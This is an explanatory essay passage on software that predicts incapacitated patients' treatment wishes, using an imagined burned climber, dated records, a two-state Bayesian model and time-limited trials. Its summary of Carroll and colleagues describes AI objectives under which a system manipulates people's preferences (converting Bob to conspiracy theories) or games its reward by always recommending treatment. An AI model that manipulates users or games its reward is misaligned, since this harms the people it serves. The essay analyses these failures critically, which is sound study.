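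*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses the same problem for AI systems that interact with people over time. It starts from the Markov decision process, a standard model in which a system takes an action, its situation changes, and a fixed reward function scores the result. In the paper's version, the score is *R*θ(*s*, *a*, *s*′), where *s* is the situation before the action *a*, *s*′ is the situation after it, and θ is the cognitive state of the person judging, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ as well as *s*, so the same person can score the same event differently at different times.

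They call a problem normatively ambiguous if no policy (a rule for choosing actions) is best according to every state of mind the person could reach. Situation B fits this definition because stopping treatment is best by the standards in the climber's emails, while continuing is best by the standards she would have if she adapted.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a developer might choose, several of which resemble the targets above. An *initial reward* objective judges everything by the person's starting preferences, as the last-capable target does in B. A system with this objective can keep acting on those preferences after the person has legitimately changed her mind, and can leave her extremely badly off by her own later standards. For instance, it would still recommend treating someone who had once asked for every possible treatment but might now find each day unbearable.

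A *final reward* objective evaluates everything by the preferences the person ends up with, much like the after-adapting target. Carroll and colleagues warn that this leaves the system free to change people into those who will approve. A preference predictor could fail under this objective without manipulating anyone. If a developer rewarded it whenever a patient later endorsed its recommendation, patients who died after it recommended stopping treatment could not endorse that recommendation, while some of those it recommended treating would be glad to be alive. The predictor could then earn the most reward by recommending treatment every time.

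A *real-time reward* objective adds up the person's judgments of each moment as she lives it. In the researchers' toy example, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who hates them at first but comes to love them. He scores the first exposure at −100 and each later one at +100, so a system that looks far enough ahead will convert him. Burn care can have a similar pattern of early misery and later satisfaction. Adding up Cowart's satisfaction over the first seven years might favour stopping treatment, while including the rest of his life might favour continuing. Neither total would include his objection to having been treated.

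Bob's example seems sinister because he becomes a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence seem desirable. Likewise, if the climber later values her life at +60, she might have learned that she was wrong about dependence, or she might have given up hoping for anything better. People would judge these cases differently, even though the numbers are the same.

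A *natural shifts* objective uses the preferences that the person would have developed if the system had done nothing. This makes sense for an app that recommends videos, because its users would go on living and changing without it. In situation B, if doing nothing means withholding treatment, the climber dies and develops no further preferences. If doing nothing means that the predictor never existed, the baseline is whatever her sister and doctors would have decided, which could vary between hospitals.

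A developer could also choose a *privileged reward*, which treats one set of preferences as the correct one. This comes close to the deeper-values target, but Carroll and colleagues note that someone still has to make the moral choice of which set to privilege. Another objective restricts the system to looking one step ahead, though it can still influence people in harmful ways. A third forbids the system to alter the natural course of the person's preferences, which often leaves inaction as the only permitted policy.

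Their most cautious proposal, *ParetoUD*, allows a policy only if the person would rate it at least as highly as inaction in every state of mind they could reach. It gives no guidance beyond inaction on the climber's life-or-death decision, because her earlier and later selves disagree. It is more useful for smaller decisions. Both selves would presumably want better pain relief during dressing changes, so her doctors could provide it without knowing which self has more authority. Cowart's surgeons could have given him better pain relief on the same grounds.

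Carroll and colleagues find fault with all eight objectives and suspect that no definitive answer exists. They remain cautiously optimistic because people often help friends whose preferences change, even without a complete theory of how to do it. In Pettigrew's terms, the initial-reward objective gives all the weight to the earlier self, and the final-reward objective gives it all to the last self. The analysis helps a developer see what can go wrong with each choice of weights, but it does not justify any of them.

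### Anchoring to the present or the aspirational self

Many people want to change who they are. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, discusses AI advisers that would help users live better by their own standards. Such an adviser would keep two models of a user, one of who she is now and one of who she hopes to become. When she asked for advice, it would compare the two and suggest whatever seemed most likely to narrow the gap.

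Lang calls the resulting difficulty the Anchoring Problem. An adviser can "drop anchor", holding a user to the values she started with, but it may then treat real growth as a lapse. Or it can "chase the horizon", adjusting to whatever she now values or aspires to, and may accept a lapse as growth. People's ideas of who they want to be are also an uncertain guide, because they can be incomplete, romanticised or contradictory, and they change.

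A predictor based on the climber's aspirations would still fail in situation B. Before the explosion, she presumably hoped to become a better climber and to need other people even less, so the person she aspired to be might reject life with burns more firmly than she did. In situation C, she might hope to become more patient about accepting help. An adviser that still relied on her earlier values would wrongly treat this as a failure to live up to ideals she had abandoned.

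Lang proposes that the adviser reason with the user. It would point out conflicts between what she says, hopes for and does, and ask whether she is giving in to a difficulty or has reconsidered. It should require a strong reason for a drastic change, and a transformative experience might be one. This approach suits the climber during the two years in C when she could have answered such questions. It cannot work for a sedated patient, and Lang gives such advice less authority than substituted judgment. A P4 would therefore have to weigh her changed values in the very cases where she could not discuss them.

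### Four obstacles to checking a prediction

Choosing a target does not tell a developer whether the predictor hits it. Earp and colleagues give four reasons why predictions for incapacitated patients are hard to verify:

1. There may be no specific record of what the patient wanted, or how she thought about the question, before she lost capacity.
2. Nobody can ask her to confirm the prediction while she lacks capacity.
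3. If doctors withhold treatment and she dies, or if she never regains capacity for some other reason, nobody can ask her afterwards.
4. If she does regain capacity, her answer may differ from the one she would have given before she lost it.

They point out that the same obstacles apply to surrogates and to any other method of predicting what a patient wants. A critic therefore cannot use these obstacles to show that relatives are more reliable than software.

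The obstacles are more serious for some targets than for others. Missing records, sedation and death leave researchers without an answer to compare with the prediction. A recovered patient gives an answer, but it may be to a different question. If the climber recovered in B and said she was glad of the grafts, that would be good evidence about the after-adapting target but much weaker evidence about what she had wanted before the explosion.

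Earp and colleagues propose two ways to check accuracy. The first is to test a P4 and other tools on the hypothetical scenarios already used to test surrogates. The second is to study people who are close to losing capacity, or who turn out to have been close to it. Researchers would give the predictors only data from before the loss, then compare the predictions with what the patients said shortly beforehand and, where relevant, after recovery. Earp and colleagues acknowledge that these designs do not remove the underlying uncertainty, but consider them better than giving up on prediction.

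The scenario method allows a fair comparison because every predictor is tested on the same questions, but the answers are still about an imagined condition. A summary published by the American Bar Foundation compares studies of this type to the *Newlywed Game*, an American television quiz in which couples guess each other's answers. It objects that they assume, among other things, that patients' preferences are knowable and that "time stands still".

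The method would also score the P4 against the treatment a patient says she would choose, whereas Earp and colleagues, in their answer to Schwan, want it to identify the treatment that fits her commitments. Suppose the man who fears needles says in the survey that he would refuse an intravenous drug. If the P4 correctly identified the drug as fitting his deeper values, the researchers would mark its prediction wrong. If cases like his are rare, this will hardly affect the average accuracy. To test directly whether the P4 identifies treatments that fit patients' deeper values, though, researchers would need another way to establish a person's commitments, perhaps by discussing the decision with him at length after treating his fear.

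Studying people before and after they lose capacity is closer to the climber's problem. It is practical for patients with a progressive disease or a planned operation that carries a risk of long sedation. Researchers could ask them about treatment the week before and again after they recover. To study burns, they would have to question a very large number of healthy people and wait for a few to be burned.

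### Why a good predictor could score badly

Suppose researchers overcame these difficulties and tested a predictor that is right about patients' earlier preferences 80% of the time. Each patient either wants a treatment or does not. The researchers compare the predictions with what patients say after recovery, by which time 25% have reversed their preference. Assume for now that the predictor is equally accurate about the earlier preferences of those who reverse and those who do not.

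Among the 75% who kept their preference, the predictor is right 80% of the time. Among the 25% who reversed, a correct prediction of the old preference is now wrong, and a wrong one is now right by luck, so the predictor scores only 20%. Its overall score is:

0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65, or 65%

The predictor's accuracy fell by 15 percentage points, to 65%, but it is no worse at estimating what patients wanted before their injuries. If it was meant to predict those earlier preferences, the drop reflects how many patients changed, and the developers should not count it as error. If it was meant to predict what patients would want after adapting, 65% is its true accuracy, and the developers need a better predictor.

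In general, if a share *r* of patients reverse their preferences, a predictor with an accuracy of *a* for earlier preferences will score *a* − *r*(2*a* − 1) against later ones. In this test, even a perfect predictor of earlier preferences would score only 75%. The reversals also narrow the gap in scores between good and mediocre predictors. If surrogates were right about earlier preferences 68% of the time, they would score 59% against later ones, and the predictor's lead over them would shrink from 12 points to 6 with no change in either's predictions. Surrogates who had noticed the patients changing might score higher than 59%.

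However, reversals may not be spread evenly across patients. Keswani and colleagues found that people whose answers and priorities kept shifting were harder to predict, and the same may be true of patients. If the predictor were right about the earlier preferences of 80% of patients overall but only 60% of those who later reversed, it would score 75% against later preferences, because more of its wrong predictions would match what patients came to prefer. So researchers cannot correct for change by adding 15 points to a score measured against recovered patients' preferences.

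Studies that test a predictor need to record each patient's preference both before and after the loss of capacity. They could then report accuracy for each separately, along with the share of patients who reversed. A result of 65% for later preferences could come from a predictor that is right about earlier preferences 80% of the time when a quarter of patients reverse, or from one that is right 65% of the time when nobody does. Bioethics Today mentions a complaint by Sulmasy and Snyder about "false accuracy and false certainty" in claims about what a patient would have wanted, and a percentage is open to the same complaint if the study doesn't specify which preference was predicted.

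## How a predictor could handle a break in values

Software cannot tell from the climber's emails alone whether the explosion has changed her values. But developers can design a predictor that keeps her statements from before the injury separate from later ones and makes no recommendation when it has no basis for choosing between them. A hospital could use the predictor in six steps, although no published study has tested the steps labelled as proposals.

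1. *Ask the patient.* If she has capacity, or doctors can restore it before anyone has to decide, nobody consults the predictor. This is already the rule in law and ethics.
2. *Date each statement and record her health when she made it.* The P4's designers imagine a predictor citing dated evidence. Recording her health as well is a proposal.
3. *Treat the injury as a possible break in values.* This is a proposal.
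4. *Report separate predictions for her earlier and later values.* This is a proposal.
5. *Make no recommendation if the two predictions conflict and the evidence cannot settle which applies.* This is a proposal.
6. *Leave the decision to people.* The P4's designers already intend this.

### Asking first and keeping dated records

In situation B, the climber's doctors may be able to lighten her sedation and control her pain well enough to ask her about the grafts. If surgery can safely wait three days and she may be able to talk by then, waiting is better than relying on a prediction. However, a patient can be awake and still lack capacity, as the burn survivors interviewed by Gerrek and colleagues made clear. If she lacks capacity, the doctors should still record what she says and her condition at the time.

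Earp and colleagues give the example of a P4 citing as evidence an email of June 6, 1990, in which a man called John wrote that he would never want to be kept alive in the state of a friend's father, who could not communicate after a stroke. A surrogate can look up the email and ask what has happened to John since. It would also help to know whether John was healthy when he wrote it, and so only imagining the condition.

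Here is what three entries in the climber's record might look like in situation C:

| When she said it | Her health | What she said | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six years before the explosion | Healthy | She would rather die than live disfigured and dependent | How she imagined such a life |
| Five weeks after it | In severe pain during a dressing change | "No more" | Probably her view of that dressing change |
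| Twenty months after it | Living with scars and a carer | She was wrong about what she could bear | Her view of life with burns |

The record should also describe the condition she had in mind, because people may disagree later about whether she is in it. *Translation of patients' advance directives in intensive care units* describes a German study of 477 patients who died in intensive care, 13% of whom had directives. Clinicians did not apply half of these because they thought the patient's health did not match the condition in the directive. A later review of the medical records found that it had matched in 89% of cases. The reviewers knew every patient had died, which may have made the match look clearer than it had at the bedside. Still, the disagreement suggests many descriptions were vague, and "disfigured and dependent" is no clearer.

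### A model with two states

With dated statements, a developer can treat the injury as a possible break in the patient's values. In the simplest model, the climber's values either changed at the injury or stayed the same. Suppose the developer estimates from studies of other patients that the probability of a change is 0.3. If her values stayed the same, each statement she makes after the injury has a 0.1 probability of favouring treatment, matching her imagined archive, where 4 of 40 earlier statements favoured it. If her values changed, the probability is 0.8. These inputs are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for burns patients.

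If she has said nothing since the injury, the probability that she would favour treatment after living with her burns is:

0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31

Now suppose she has made one statement in favour of treatment since the injury. Such a statement is much more likely after a break, so it raises the probability that there has been one. By Bayes' rule, the new probability is:

(0.3 × 0.8) / 0.31 = 0.77

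The prediction becomes 0.77 × 0.8 + 0.23 × 0.1, or 0.64. A second favourable statement raises the probability of a break to 0.96 and the prediction to 0.78. If her only later statement had opposed treatment, the probability of a break would have fallen to 0.09 and the prediction to 0.16.

In this model, a large archive does not outweigh a recent change of mind, as it can when all her statements are pooled. Four hundred old emails with the same proportion in favour would still give a probability of 0.1 if nothing had changed, and would not make a break seem less likely. If five of her six later statements favour treatment, the prediction is almost 0.8.

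The calculation assumes the statements are independent. If the climber made all six on one good afternoon, a developer should probably count them as one statement. The result would then be 0.64 if they favoured treatment overall. The model also treats a break as all or nothing, but she might come to accept her scars in months and a carer's help only after years, or never.

A doctor might also misread the figure of 0.31 as meaning that the climber is mildly opposed to treatment. In the model, she is either strongly opposed, with a 10% chance of favouring treatment, or strongly in favour, with an 80% chance of favouring it. The predictor should therefore report both figures and the probability of a break, instead of combining them into one number.

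Keswani and colleagues ask whether an AI system should follow a person's earlier preference, the later one, neither, or perhaps an average. They think the answer depends on whether the change is arbitrary or reflects new values. An average hides the change from the people who have to judge which kind it is.

### Relying on other patients' data

The predictor estimates the starting probability of a break in values from data on other patients. This probability affects the prediction most when the climber has said nothing since the injury. The table shows how the prediction varies with the starting probability.

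| Starting probability of a break | No later statement | One favourable statement | Two favourable statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| 0.3 | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.79 |

The starting probability accounts for most of the result when there are no favourable statements, but it hardly matters after two. Based on the climber's own emails, the probability that she would support treatment is 0.1, and other patients' experiences raise it to 0.31. This increase is open to the same objection as the P3, that a decision made for her should draw on her own reasons, not on what similar people want.

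An imaginary case in *Can an Algorithm be My Healthcare Proxy?* (McElfresh, Dooley and colleagues, 2020) shows how easily a predictor can present other people's answers as the patient's own. A woman is in a coma after a car accident and has almost no chance of cognitive recovery. She had told a decision tool called CareDecider that she was strongly religious, and 97% of the strongly religious patients in its database want life-sustaining treatment in all circumstances. Partly on that basis, the tool reports with 94% confidence that she would want aggressive measures to keep her alive. Her doctor could easily mistake this prediction for her own decision.

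A defender of the two-state model can reply that leaving out other patients' data also makes an assumption. It amounts to setting the probability of a break at zero, and the climber never said that her values could not change. Her surgeons also use other patients' results to predict how well her hands will work, and nobody thinks this disrespects her autonomy.

The reply is convincing as long as the predictor is estimating how she is likely to change, but it does not show that she has chosen to let that estimate count against her refusal. Suppose she had written, "I know most people get used to it, and I still don't want it." A predictor using data about adaptation might correctly predict that she would be glad of treatment later, but she would already have considered that possibility and rejected it as a reason for treatment.

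### When to make no recommendation

In situation B, the predictor would report a 10% chance that the climber favours treatment if her values stay the same and an 80% chance if they change. Since she has made no later statement, nothing she has said indicates which applies. The predictor should show both results and make no recommendation, even though the combined figure is below 50% for every starting probability in the table.

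One favourable statement may not be enough either, because the prediction then ranges from 0.43 to 0.72 depending on the starting probability. Two favourable statements raise it above 0.7 throughout the table, so in situation C the predictor could reasonably report that she would want treatment. In situation D, developers do not know how likely a patient with her brain damage is to say that she wants to live, with or without a break in values. They also cannot settle whether such a statement should have authority, so the predictor should again make no recommendation.

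Sometimes "unknown" is the correct answer even when the patient can speak. *Value placed on comfort vs life prolongation among patients* reports a survey of 933 people on dialysis, which does the work of failed kidneys. If they became seriously ill, 48.4% would value care focused on comfort, 19.2% would value care focused on living longer, and 32.4% were unsure. A predictor that could only answer "comfort" or "longer life" would misrepresent almost a third of these patients.

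A predictor that makes no recommendation for some patients may leave out those whose families most want help. Skipping patients can also make it look more accurate than it is. Suppose a predictor is right about 80 of 100 patients. If its developers let it skip ten of the 20 it gets wrong, its accuracy rises to 89%, although its predictions are no better. Tests should therefore report how often a predictor gives no answer, and for which patients.

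### What people should do with the predictions

If the predictor makes no recommendation, the climber's sister and doctors still have to decide. Earp and colleagues want hospital policies to keep surrogates and clinicians responsible for every treatment decision. They would let families choose whether to consult a P4, unless the patient is known to have wanted one.

Some of their critics doubt that families would remain free in practice. Blumenthal-Barby and colleagues worry that people facing a painful choice will find it hard to resist a direct, numerical answer. Rahimzadeh fears that surrogates who disagree with a P4 will feel they have to prove it wrong. Earp and colleagues reply that clinicians already expect families to give reasons when they disagree. They also suggest introducing the tool in small studies that measure any pressure to defer to it.

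Reporting two predictions might reduce this pressure, because the sister would have no single answer to defer to. She and the doctors would first have to discuss whether the climber's earlier or later values should count.

Earp and colleagues also suggest that disagreement between a surrogate and the predictor could be useful, because explaining it might reveal that the surrogate is following her own wishes. After an injury, the explanation might instead be that she knows something missing from the software's data. In situation C, if a P4 predicts refusal and the sister objects, the doctors should ask whether the climber has said anything that is not in the archive.

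People can also resist a change in a loved one's values. In *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, a few participants said they would override a partner's present wishes if they thought those wishes were unreasonable or conflicted with past ones. A sister who thought this way might dismiss everything the climber said after the explosion as out of character. A dated record would at least let the doctors see that the climber had changed her mind and given reasons.

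### Leeway instructions

The climber could have made this easier by saying in advance how far others could depart from her refusal. Several studies, including a 1992 study of dialysis patients by Sehgal and colleagues, suggest that many patients want to give surrogates considerable leeway.

In *Micromanaging Death*, Hawkins, Ditto and colleagues (2005) also asked patients and surrogates how patients want others to make decisions for them. On average, patients wanted surrogates to have more leeway than the surrogates thought they should have. Very few patients wanted the tight control that a standard directive implies. The climber's sister might therefore follow the emails more strictly than the climber would have wanted, but she cannot tell from an average whether the climber was one of the exceptions.

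People's views on leeway can also change. *How Important Is 'Accuracy' of Surrogate Decision-Making for Research Participation?* examined consent to medical research, which differs from consent to treatment because research may not benefit the patient. After a group discussion of the issues, people were more willing than a comparison group to let a surrogate depart from their stated wishes. A month later, the difference had disappeared for a vaccine study but was present for a riskier gene-transfer study, for which 71% of those who had taken part in the discussion would allow leeway.

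An instruction that grants "some leeway" would be more useful if it specified who may depart from the refusal, for what reasons and for how long. The climber might have written that her sister could accept treatment if surgeons expected her hands to recover, but not merely because burn survivors usually adapt. She might also have said whether her sister should listen to her if she asked to live after losing capacity. *Ethical and Legal Concerns Associated With Withdrawing Mechanical Circulatory Support* explains that in the United States a combined directive both names a surrogate and gives instructions about treatment, so it could include all of this.

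Few people are likely to write anything so detailed. The American Society of Nephrology (2016) reported that about half of dialysis patients in one study had a directive, but only 3% of those directives specifically addressed dialysis at the end of life. If most dialysis patients with directives did not address the treatment keeping them alive, healthy people are unlikely to leave instructions about burns.

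Software could help by giving patients better questions. McElfresh and colleagues describe a second imaginary tool, PrefList, which uses a patient's health history to choose the questions. For example, a 73-year-old man whose lung cancer is in remission is asked whether his preferences would change if he had a terminal illness and a year to live, and then if he had only a month. His doctors see only his answers, not a prediction based on them. With a similar tool, the climber could have said whether she would still refuse treatment if she kept the use of her hands.

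This largely avoids the objection to the P3, because other patients' data affect which questions the climber receives, but she answers them herself. However, a tool trained mostly on one kind of patient might select uninformative questions for everyone else. The climber would still be guessing about a life she had never lived, though she could decide how far others should trust her guess.

### How training an agent can change a person's answer

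People might also work out such preferences with software like the resuscitation agent in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*. In four workshops, 15 people aged 41 to 68 trained the agent by choosing the activities and goals of care that mattered to them and rating from 1 to 10 how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. In each of five rounds, they made their own decision, saw the agent's, and could then change their settings.

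Nine of the 15 participants revised at least one preference. They rarely changed the activities they valued, but their goals and trade-offs varied more. One woman lowered her ratings for both pain and cost from 5 to 1 after reading a scenario about long dependence and a nursing home. Reading a few paragraphs about a condition altered some answers even though nobody's health had changed. However, some participants changed their settings deliberately to steer the agent.

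The agent used only the latest round of answers, so it would follow a change of mind immediately, but it would follow careless answers just as quickly.

*Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* reports that participants accepted 65 of the agent's 75 recommendations, or about 87%. However, only 56 of the recommendations, or about 75%, matched the choice the person had just made. In the other 19 cases, the agent and the person initially disagreed, and nine times the person switched to the agent's recommendation.

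These people may have realised that the agent's answer fitted their values better. One woman said it gave her words for what she was feeling. But they may also have been swayed by a well-written explanation, and the researchers did not ask them again later without the agent. If the climber had trained such an agent, her sister might be unable to tell which of the climber's preferences had come from it.

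A developer should therefore not treat acceptance as a measure of accuracy. The developer would do better to record a person's answer before she sees the agent's, keep both answers, and ask her again some weeks later without showing her either one. The researchers also recommend specifying which information can change the agent's decisions and who may supply it, and recording the reasons for major changes. In situation C, such rules would determine whether the climber's friends could add what she had told them after the injury.

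Several participants did not want to give a simple yes or no. One said his answer would depend on the conditions, and another suggested showing percentages. Some wanted a human witness or wanted a person to take final responsibility. These requests suit a predictor that reports separate results and leaves the decision to people.

### Whether doubt should favour treatment

When doctors cannot tell from the evidence what the climber would want, they may argue for treating her because death is irreversible, whereas she can refuse further treatment once she regains capacity. Treating her also gives her a chance to say what she wants.

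The strength of this argument depends on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose wrongly letting her die is *k* times as bad as wrongly treating her. Treatment then has the lower expected harm if the probability that she would want it is above 1 / (1 + *k*). At the model's combined probability of 0.31, *k* must be above about 2.2. If her doctors considered only her earlier values and used 0.1, *k* would have to be above 9.

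Many people would accept a *k* of 3, and some would accept 10. But someone who thought a wrongful death 99 times as bad as unwanted treatment would treat any patient with more than a 1% chance of wanting to be treated. There is almost always that much doubt, so this would override nearly every advance refusal.

People who make this argument also tend to underestimate the harm of unwanted treatment, which is irreversible too. Cowart went through 14 months of treatment, and respecting his wishes afterwards could not undo that.

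*Flaws in advance directives that request withdrawing assisted feeding in late-stage dementia* (Terman, Steinberg and Hinerman, 2022) describes another case in which treatment continued for years. Margaret Bentley, a Canadian nurse, had cared for people dying slowly of dementia. In 1991 she wrote a directive to spare herself the same death, and her husband and daughter promised to help. When she developed advanced dementia, her nursing home refused to stop feeding her by hand. A judge thought her directive might cover only tube feeding, and staff took her apparent cooperation as a sign that she wanted to eat.

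Terman and colleagues say that the feeding continued for five years and that she moaned in pain when staff moved her. They argue for stronger directives and think accepting food may be only a reflex, though others may see it as a present wish. Her family could not rely on her regaining capacity and settling the question, and the same may be true of the climber in situation D. But the climber's statement that she does not want to die is much clearer evidence of what she wants now than accepting a spoonful of food.

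Even a patient who regains capacity may not be able to reverse the decision to treat. The climber can refuse a ventilator while she depends on one, or grafts while her wounds are open. Once she has healed and can breathe unaided, she has no life-sustaining treatment left to refuse. Cowart tried to kill himself twice after leaving hospital, so his doctors had not merely delayed a choice he could safely make later.

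Terman and colleagues add that ignoring directives can lead to premature deaths, because people who expect doctors to overrule them may kill themselves while they still can, losing years of reasonably good life. This is a serious problem for people newly diagnosed with dementia, but it hardly applies to burns, which come without warning.

The argument from irreversibility is therefore strongest early in situation B, when the climber is likely to regain capacity, her doctors can control much of her pain, and she will still need treatment that she could refuse. It weakens as treatment continues and those conditions no longer hold.

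### Time-limited trials

One compromise is a time-limited trial, in which doctors and the surrogate agree to treat a patient for a set period and then decide again. They also agree on what would count as improvement and what would justify stopping. The climber's trial might last four weeks, with strict standards for pain relief, and end earlier if she regained capacity. By the end, her surgeons would know more about her hands, and she might be able to say what she wanted.

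Her answer would be useful, but four weeks is too soon to show how she will feel after adapting. Suppose that, at this stage, 40% of patients who will later value their lives favour treatment, as do 10% of those who won't. If the climber opposes treatment, the probability of an eventual break falls only from 0.3 to 0.22, so her early refusal is weak evidence that she would not change later. But if she has capacity when she refuses, her doctors must respect her decision whatever the model predicts.

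No trial length would suit every patient. Cowart would have allowed a day at most for a patient in pain like his. Yet he took seven years to find life really worth living, which is too long for any trial. A trial that doctors keep extending until the patient is glad of it no longer tests anything.

The agreement should therefore specify who may extend the trial and what new evidence would justify doing so, and it should schedule the review while stopping is still possible. If the climber has her last graft and comes off the ventilator before the review, little may remain to decide. Her sister may also change over four weeks of watching the treatment, so the doctors should date the sister's statements as well.

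If the climber had signed a valid refusal of treatment that applied to these burns, English doctors could not begin a trial of treatment to see whether she changed her mind. She could, however, have included a trial in her leeway instructions by telling doctors to control her pain, treat her for up to three months and ask her again as soon as she could answer.
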